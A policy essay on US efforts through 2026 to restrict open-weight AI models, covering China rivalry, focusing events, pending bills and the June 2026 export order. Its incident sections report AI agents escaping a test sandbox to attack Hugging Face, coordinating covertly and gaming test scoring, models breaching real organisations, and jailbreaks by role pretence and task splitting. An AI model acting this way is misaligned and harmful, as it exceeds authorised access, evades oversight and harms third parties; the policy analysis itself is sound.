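By the autumn of 2026, Congress was considering measures to promote American open-weight models and keep Chinese ones out of government. It advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Representative Gabe Evans's bill would promote the use of qualifying American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times called this a double standard. For American developers, the bill is nearly the opposite of a structured access mandate, because it treats publishing weights as something to encourage.

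Several other proposals concerned government purchasing. On 1 October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban Chinese models from the Defense Department, including derivatives made through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Zhou reported in mid-October that the defence provisions had not become law and that Chinese models remained commercially available in the United States.

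The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published their joint report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. Its 12 recommendations included banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees also wanted a national open-weight initiative that would give American developers public computing power, government customers and lawful access to American frontier models for training. They accused Chinese companies of using those models in a similar way without permission.

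The committees' chairmen compared Chinese AI to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing. Downloaded weights can run without a connection to their developer, and a company can usually replace a model more easily than a network of radio masts. Cursor, the coding platform which built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But a company that keeps wanting newer models may come to depend on whoever publishes them.

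The chairmen had some evidence that Chinese models carry particular security risks. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write severely insecure code when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet. But it notes no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. Uren thought the committees were vague about the risks to companies but praised their proposal to build American alternatives.

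In November, Treasury and White House officials were also discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that companies like Airbnb would have to post the disclosure on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. When the report appeared, the administration had not adopted the idea, and it was unclear whether it was gaining support.

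### Does the timing fit?

DeepSeek released R1 too late for it to explain the failures of 2023 and 2024. By then, Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework had stalled, the Center for AI Policy had launched its model bill without a sponsor, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The Romney group's bill had lapsed 17 days earlier.

R1 and K3 also didn't stop legislators from proposing controls. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, including its ban on unreasonably risky deployment, almost five months after R1 was released. House members introduced their "kill switch" bill a week after Moonshot released K3, and Sanders and Casar proposed a licensing scheme that September. Chinese competition better explains the Trump administration's support for open weights, from the 2025 Action Plan to the testing exemption, than it explains what legislators did.

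American politicians and companies were worrying about China long before R1. In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it, and argued that open-source AI should spread freely. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that closing models would not keep American technology from China, because its spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. He also thought that forcing American developers to keep their models closed would make the United States more likely to lose its lead. Newsom said shortly before his veto that he did not want California to lose its dominance in AI, though he did not mention China in that remark.

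Rivalry with China may have contributed to some of the early failures, especially if it made politicians more reluctant to regulate AI at all. But it was also a common reason for wanting stricter controls. The Romney group named its bill the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, and McCaul's committee overwhelmingly backed export controls on AI.

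## Did the mandates fail because no catastrophe had occurred?

Legislatures often restrict a technology only after it has visibly hurt people. By late 2026 nobody had traced a mass-casualty event to an open-weight model. In November, the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that leading AI companies had recently disclosed incidents involving their own models, but that these had caused neither $1 billion in damage nor widespread deaths.

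If the mandates failed because no catastrophe had occurred, a serious incident should have changed politicians' minds. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 alarmed legislators but fell well short of catastrophe, so part of this explanation can be tested.

### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly. Under Birkland's definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to the COVID-19 pandemic.

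An event can meet this definition without killing anyone. Even a near miss can count if it makes a future disaster easy to imagine. Slow harm fits the definition poorly, even when it is enormous. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not fit, because experts had expected a pandemic and this one unfolded over months.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy field, and that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue afterwards. New laws are much less certain. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to policy change, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and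 colleagues also cite research suggesting that a single event is usually not enough to change policy, and that opportunities for new policy arise as experience of a problem accumulates.

### The drug law of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the American drug industry in 1959, mainly about high prices, and introduced a bill in 1961. By the summer of 1962, a Senate committee had stripped out much of it. On 15 July, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Congress unanimously passed a strengthened bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

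Under the old law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. The new law required the FDA's approval first, and companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. This approval requirement is close in legal form to the licences that senators proposed for AI models in 2023 and 2024.

The law addressed the disaster only loosely. Thalidomide worked well enough as a sedative that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Kelsey had also kept it from going on sale under the old rules, although its American distributor had supplied samples to doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Before the scandal broke, Kefauver already wanted companies to have to prove effectiveness. The scandal won him the votes for much of a bill he had already written, though not for its provisions on prices.

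A disaster could have helped the AI mandates in the same way, since several drafts were available by the end of 2024. But the FDA had existed for decades when Congress expanded its powers, while most AI proposals needed a new office. The FDA can also order a company to stop selling a drug, and patients will eventually run out of it, whereas people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely.

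Governments sometimes act on a prediction. In 1974 two chemists calculated that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. American regulators banned most of these sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The ban was easier because manufacturers had cheap substitutes. Opponents of AI mandates argued that hosted models were not an adequate substitute for open ones, so legislators would have had to accept a larger and more disputed loss.

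### How much evidence should come first?

On 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers published a statement on how legislators should deal with uncertainty about AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that for "highly committal policy" the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The researchers worried that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the danger could do more harm than good. They still wanted governments to act in the meantime, and called for transparency from developers, early warning systems and a plan, agreed in advance, for matching policy responses to possible dangers.

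Some politicians and investors made a similar argument. The California Democrats who asked Newsom to veto the bill wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and Newsom also asked for an empirical basis in his veto message. In December 2024, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that the government should depart from existing rules only once it understood AI's marginal risk compared with other computer systems.

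In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that waiting for evidence biases policy towards harms that are familiar and easy to measure. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions were one reason engineers' warnings were not taken seriously enough before it exploded on its tenth.

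They also pointed out that tobacco and oil companies had delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof. Five of the statement's 17 authors had ties to AI businesses that it did not disclose. This is a fair complaint, but it does not show that the argument was wrong. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because cigarette companies were hiding evidence of deaths that had already happened, while in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence about open-weight models.

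Casper and colleagues distinguished substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their models, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks or report incidents. They argued that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since these rules produce the missing evidence and cost relatively little. But they accepted that ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules.

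A ban on publishing weights is a substantive rule, so their argument supports compulsory testing or disclosure much more than it supports a structured access mandate.

The better argument for restricting open weights early is that nobody can undo their release. Its force depends on what the first disaster is expected to look like. If a minor attack with an open-weight model is likely to come before a major one, a legislature can wait for the minor one and then act. If the first serious misuse could start a pandemic, waiting for proof is too dangerous. No study can settle in advance which of these to expect, and people who disagreed about SB 1047 often disagreed on this question.

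### The California report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern advanced AI. One was Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the September statement. Rishi Bommasani, the statement's first author, was one of the two lead writers of the group's final report, published on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill, but it said legislators should consider evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harm that had already occurred. It gave the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody needs to watch explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage.

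One of their examples was the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to count the computers on the internet. It got out of his control and disrupted 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, and the worm was a focusing event: sudden, harmful and widely reported. But the main result was the student's criminal conviction, and policymakers did not require structural changes to make the internet more secure. By the time the internet became commercial, its early weaknesses were very hard to fix.

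Bommasani and colleagues also thought the evidence had changed since the veto. Their examples included AI companies' own warnings about biological weapons, some of which had appeared since the group's March draft. They warned that the opportunity to set up good rules might not last. They did not claim to know whether the most worried experts were right, but said that if they were, the cost of inaction would be "extremely high".

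The report nevertheless mainly recommended process rules: disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents. Senator Wiener drew on them when he revised SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Both sides of the argument about evidence had already supported more transparency, which probably made disclosure the easiest rule to enact. Neither side's main recommendations included a restriction on publishing weights.

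### Incidents with hosted models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It believed the Chinese government was behind the attack. The hackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, though, and the model's reports sometimes included passwords that did not work.

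Because Anthropic hosted Claude, it could study the hackers' conversations, close their accounts and warn the victims. The incident was good evidence that hosting helps a company respond to an attack, but also that the company's safeguards may not prevent one.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for immediate AI regulation. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told him that people seeking regulatory capture were using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. But the main response in Congress came from the House Homeland Security Committee, which asked Dario Amodei to testify about the attack. The committee was interested in how foreign governments use American AI and cloud services, not in whether developers should publish weights.

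The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had a much larger political effect. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model when its agents broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

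Thubron, in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, reported that some critics disputed OpenAI's description of a model going rogue and blamed sloppy engineering, while others suspected a publicity stunt. Whichever explanation is right, both models were running under OpenAI's control, and one was not available to the public, so a law forbidding OpenAI to publish their weights would not have prevented the incident.

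OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. They could hardly have written the whole bill in that time. Their announcement also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The government had restricted access to those models because of their hacking abilities, not because of an attack. As with Kefauver's bill, the incident probably gave the sponsors a good opportunity to propose something they already wanted.

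The bill's coverage is better evidence of what worried the sponsors. It would cover only companies that, among other conditions, operate an AI system and offer it to outside users through a hosted service, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Those companies would need to be able to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce the system's computing power or shut it down, all of which a host can do. One trigger for an emergency order would be a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, so the sponsors were worried about a model obtaining its weights without permission, not about a company deciding to publish them.

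More incidents followed, again involving models running under their developers' control. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites.

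In September Senator Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. That month Sanders and Casar introduced a licensing bill that would restrict open weights as well as hosted models. But the attacks were mainly an argument for better testing, containment and shutdown, because they had happened before or without any publication of weights.

A supporter of structured access could instead argue that OpenAI was able to stop its agents, whereas nobody could have stopped an equally capable model running on thousands of private machines. Defenders of open weights could reply that OpenAI's control of the model had not protected Hugging Face, and that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack. Each side could plausibly cite the incident as support, and Birkland would expect this kind of dispute after a focusing event.

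### Incidents with open-weight models

Hackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, which sent instructions to Alibaba's Qwen model and ran the commands the model wrote in reply. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. Even in this case, the hackers reached the model through a service run by Hugging Face rather than running the weights on a private machine.

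A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known ransomware powered by AI. It ran on the smaller of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI had published weeks earlier. The software turned out to be a research project at New York University, and ESET had not seen anyone use it in a real attack. But it showed that malicious software could use a model running locally, where no company could see the requests.

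Neither case came close to a catastrophe. But the lack of known disasters with open-weight models is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because attacks with these models are harder to trace. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign by looking at activity on its own service. If the same hackers had used a downloaded model on their own computers, the victims might have noticed the break-ins without learning that AI was involved. A count of known incidents will therefore tend to make hosted models look more dangerous by comparison, though this does not mean that many attacks with open-weight models have gone unnoticed.

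Legislators did respond to the one harm that open-weight models had clearly made worse, fake sexual images of real people. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. It also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not restrict developers from publishing the models.

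In February 2025, Britain's government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess or distribute AI tools made or adapted to create sexual images of children. Publishing the weights of such a tool would therefore be illegal. But the bill covers models based on their purpose, not their general capability, so it would not keep frontier models behind structured access.

Legislators also learned about these images more gradually than they would learn about an oil spill. Victims, schools and charities reported more and more cases over several years, which fits what DeLeo and colleagues call indicators better than it fits a focusing event. Because the harm was visible in individual pictures, it was natural for legislators to ban the pictures.

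### Would a catastrophe have changed the outcome?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 and New York's passed the original RAISE Act, with its ban on unreasonably risky releases, before any of the attacks described above became public. The lack of a catastrophe can therefore explain those two failures only through its effect on the governors' decisions. A recent disaster would have made it much harder for Newsom to argue that the evidence was lacking, or for Hochul to negotiate away the ban. Newsom had written that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but accepting that principle was easier than signing a disputed bill because of it.

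The explanation fits Congress better. Its committees had thousands of other bills to consider, and nothing had forced them to deal with AI models first. House members quickly introduced a bill after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that a visible incident could change this. No federal law had followed by early December 2026, but that is weak evidence that the incidents failed to persuade Congress. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though Congress had already been debating oil pollution for years.

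The kind of disaster would also have mattered. A larger version of the Hugging Face attack would probably have strengthened the case for shutdown powers and stricter tests, which would still have let developers publish weights. A structured access mandate would have needed an attack that investigators could trace to a downloaded model and that a hosted model's safeguards would plausibly have stopped. If that had happened in the summer of 2024, Congress could have based a bill on the Romney group's existing framework for tiered licences.

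## What could bring a mandate back?

For 18 days in June 2026, an American company needed government permission before letting any foreigner use its two newest AI models. The government relied on export law in a way that Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. Both models were hosted, so the order did not restrict open weights. But it convinced many commentators that Congress should decide when the government may block a model, and by early December several proposals would have given the government that power. Few of them would have stopped developers from publishing weights.

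### The June 2026 export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and passed certain questions about hacking and biology to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on the evening of Friday 12 June, saying it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI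 models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would practically stop new releases.

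The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, said it made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same exploit. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series. If Anthropic was right, the order stopped people from doing something with Fable 5 that they could already do with a model on their own machines. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the danger.

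On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

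The episode showed that developers keep more control over a model when they host it. Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide in one evening, fixed the flaw and restored access. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived.

It also gave foreign customers a good reason to want their own copies. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes a rush to take advantage of this. Besides the release of GLM-5.2, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising, but Rio published its model two days after the letter and must have started work on it before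 the letter was sent.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

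The letter was a poor fit for the rule it cited as its legal basis. That rule covers military-intelligence users from a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter also did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

A more basic problem is that it's unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. Particular answers from the model might also count, because the export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include tools for a cyberattack. Access to the running model is the most doubtful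 possibility. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such use.

For foreigners inside the United States, the rules apply only when technology or source code is "released" to them. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. It could argue that hosted models are different, because customers can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review replies that the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from it. This is a good answer, but American companies' complaints about distillation, as this kind of copying is called, suggest that it may be more practical than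 reconstructing source code.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech asked a federal judge on 23 June to strike down the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Four House members from both parties had also questioned the order in a letter dated 18 June, which Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces. Their questions to Lutnick included whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained in unrestricted use. The order's main weakness as a precedent for structured access is that export law generally exempts published weights. A developer worried about another order would therefore be legally safer publishing its model than hosting it, though few companies would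 give away a valuable product for that reason alone.

### Voluntary tests and restricted launches

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing. It invites developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release, mainly so that officials can test the models' hacking abilities. It also invites developers to work with officials on choosing trusted partners for early access. The June letter made the testing look less voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order.

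In late June, OpenAI complied with a request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners that the government had approved. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described the treatment of Fable 5 as a de facto licensing regime that the government had improvised from powers never designed for AI. He wanted a statute even if the decision had been right.

Developers had already begun restricting some launches themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it thought the model's ability to find security flaws made wider release too risky. By June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access through the programme. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on 30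 September.

These launches were stricter than ordinary hosting, where anyone who pays can usually use the model, but some were less strict than others. OpenAI planned to open Astra to paying ChatGPT users within days and kept only its most advanced hacking abilities for vetted users. Legislators can still cite these launches. Once companies have said that a capability is too dangerous to offer to every customer, even on the companies' own servers, it is harder to argue that publishing the weights of an equally capable model would add no risk.

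### What the pending measures would do

The table compares the main federal proposals as of early December 2026. "None reported" means public descriptions of a proposal mention no such provision.

| Measure and status | Who could block a release | Trigger | Court review | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: in committee, under revision on 1 December | Commerce Secretary | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal court in Washington | Lawful with a public report, unless an order forbids release |
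| SAFE AI Act: outline, 19 November | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Promised due process, no court named | None reported |
| Warner's Secure AI Act: introduced July | Nobody | None | Not needed, since nobody can block | Lawful after the National Security Agency gets access |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks: no text on 14 September | Federal government, extent undecided | Model judged unsafe | Developer could sue | None reported |
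| Anthropic's draft: shared privately, as of November | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Similar harm, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Judge must agree first | None reported |
| Jayapal's charter framework: not introduced by 28 November | Federal government, by withholding approval | Any high-risk system | None reported | Need approval if high-risk, and may conflict with a shutdown duty |
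| Sanders–Casar bill: introduced September | A new federal agency | Advanced models, with a ban on superintelligence | None reported | Need authorisation |

The FRONTIER Act was the most developed of these. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Their earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, had proposed transparency rules and independent audits but no emergency power over models. They added that power while Washington was dealing first with the June order and then with the attack on Hugging Face.

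Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's work on a model or restrict its release. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, but the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding of imminent risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

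No other federal official could restrict a frontier model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. This limit seems designed to prevent another improvised order, but the Commerce Department might still try to use export law again by citing another reason, such as military intelligence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is plainly written on the assumption that some developers will publish weights. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first hosted a model and later published it would therefore need to issue a second public report. The bill's security requirement covers only "nonpublic" weights, and none of these provisions makes hosting the default.

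An emergency order could stop an open release only if it were issued beforehand, and even then it might only delay publication until the order expired.

The government's warning system would also have a gap. Independent assessors would have to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent danger within 72 hours, but only the largest developers would have to hire them. Those are companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A smaller company could train a covered model and publish its weights without an independent assessment.

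The bill also addresses marginal risk, though somewhat confusingly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons that is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that help from an existing open-weight model is already public. But the bill expressly excludes only information that people can find somewhere other than a foundation model. On that reading, a developer couldn't defend itself by pointing to a competitor's open-weight model, much as in the Romney group's bill.

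Senator Mark Warner's bill would let the National Security Agency examine a model for at least 21 days before release, but the developer wouldn't need approval or have to fix anything the agency found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill does not require testing to finish before release. The bill would cover any model that shows dangerous capabilities or "could be modified to exhibit" them. That wording suits open-weight models well because attackers can retrain them once they are published, but the developer could still publish the weights after the 21 days.

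The Senate talks could produce something stricter. Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, then the majority leader, were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models and a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the main dispute as being over who would run the safety tests. A duty of care could work as an indirect mandate if courts decided that no careful developer would publish a sufficiently dangerous model. Without a bill text, it is impossible to tell whether the senators intended that.

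Anthropic's draft, the October bill described earlier, gives the government the least freedom to act, since a judge would have to approve any order in advance. According to Baker Botts, the company's underlying framework covers a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company that published a dangerous model could fall outside it. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would also create an emergency power, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, does not specify which agency would use it.

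The two proposals closest to a structured access mandate came from the left. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to obtain public charters, with Congress approving any company worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that federal inspectors could order a company to shut its systems down. If such an order covered downloaded copies, it would revive the problem in the first version of SB 1047.

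The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and would ban the release of superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission in July, so the ban might cover existing models if any one of these abilities is enough to meet the definition. The bill would prevent many developers from offering their models at all, whether hosted or open.

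### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Their concern was broad, and much of it was about electricity bills and local construction, so the poll isn't evidence that voters want a rule on model weights.

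The new members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Crowell & Moring describes his federal agenda as safety and transparency requirements, independently verified standards, fines and whistleblower protection. That agenda is closer to SB 53 than to the first version of SB 1047.

Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, so they would usually need Republican votes to pass a mandate. They will also be well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto if President Trump refused to sign it. Trahan was already preparing to advance her revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte if necessary. The new version would override only state laws with weaker requirements than its own, but Lau and colleagues list no new restriction on open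 weights among the changes.

States may have more room to act. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Newsom must leave office in January 2027 because of term limits. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A state ban on publishing weights fits none of those categories, so it might survive. The earlier draft would have overridden for three years any state law that specifically regulates AI development, and Bullock opposed it mainly for that reason.

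### When could an open-weight model catch up?

A mandate would become easier to justify if an open-weight model became as capable as the hosted models that companies or officials had restricted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks. The institute's estimate is more relevant because Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their models mainly over their hacking ability, but it does not cover biology.

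| Restricted model | Catch-up date with Epoch's lag | Catch-up period with the UK institute's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | August 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | January 2027 | January to April 2027 |

The first window had closed by early December without clear public evidence that an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview at hacking. The closest candidate, Kimi K3, came out in July, before the window opened, and scored well below leading Western models on cybersecurity tests. An average lag is also a poor predictor of how long it will take to match any one model, especially if Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

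A developer may have published an equally capable open-weight model without anyone noticing. The administration excluded open-weight models from its voluntary tests, and general benchmarks don't measure exactly how well a model breaks into computers. The best sign that an open-weight model had caught up would be a government institute testing it with its safeguards removed and finding that it matched a restricted model on the same tasks.

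That finding would not necessarily lead to a mandate. Anthropic cited the abilities of other available models when it argued that the government should release Fable 5, and officials might likewise conclude that restricting hosted models no longer served much purpose. If the new open-weight model were Chinese, an American law could not remove it. A mandate would be much more likely if an American developer announced that it was about to publish such a model, because the government could still stop the release.

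The second window runs from January 2027, when the new Congress meets, to April. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act that January, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules on safety frameworks and independent assessors, so those rules could arrive after the window closes. An emergency power could be available sooner, but officials would need to know about the model before its developer published it.

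### An attack traced to open weights

If attackers used a downloaded model to cause serious harm, the first sign would probably be a report naming the model, from a security company or intelligence agency that had recovered the model or records of its use from the attackers' machines.

The FRONTIER Act would do little to help investigators trace such an attack. Developers would have to report serious incidents, including catastrophic harm, but a developer that has published its weights may not know how others used them. Reports from developers could therefore document many problems with hosted models and very few with open ones.

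The political response would also depend on how the harm came about. If attackers had used a model to find software flaws, legislators might give defenders earlier access to similar models, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. Earlier access would help less against a biological attack, because defenders cannot fix people's immune systems as quickly as they can fix software.

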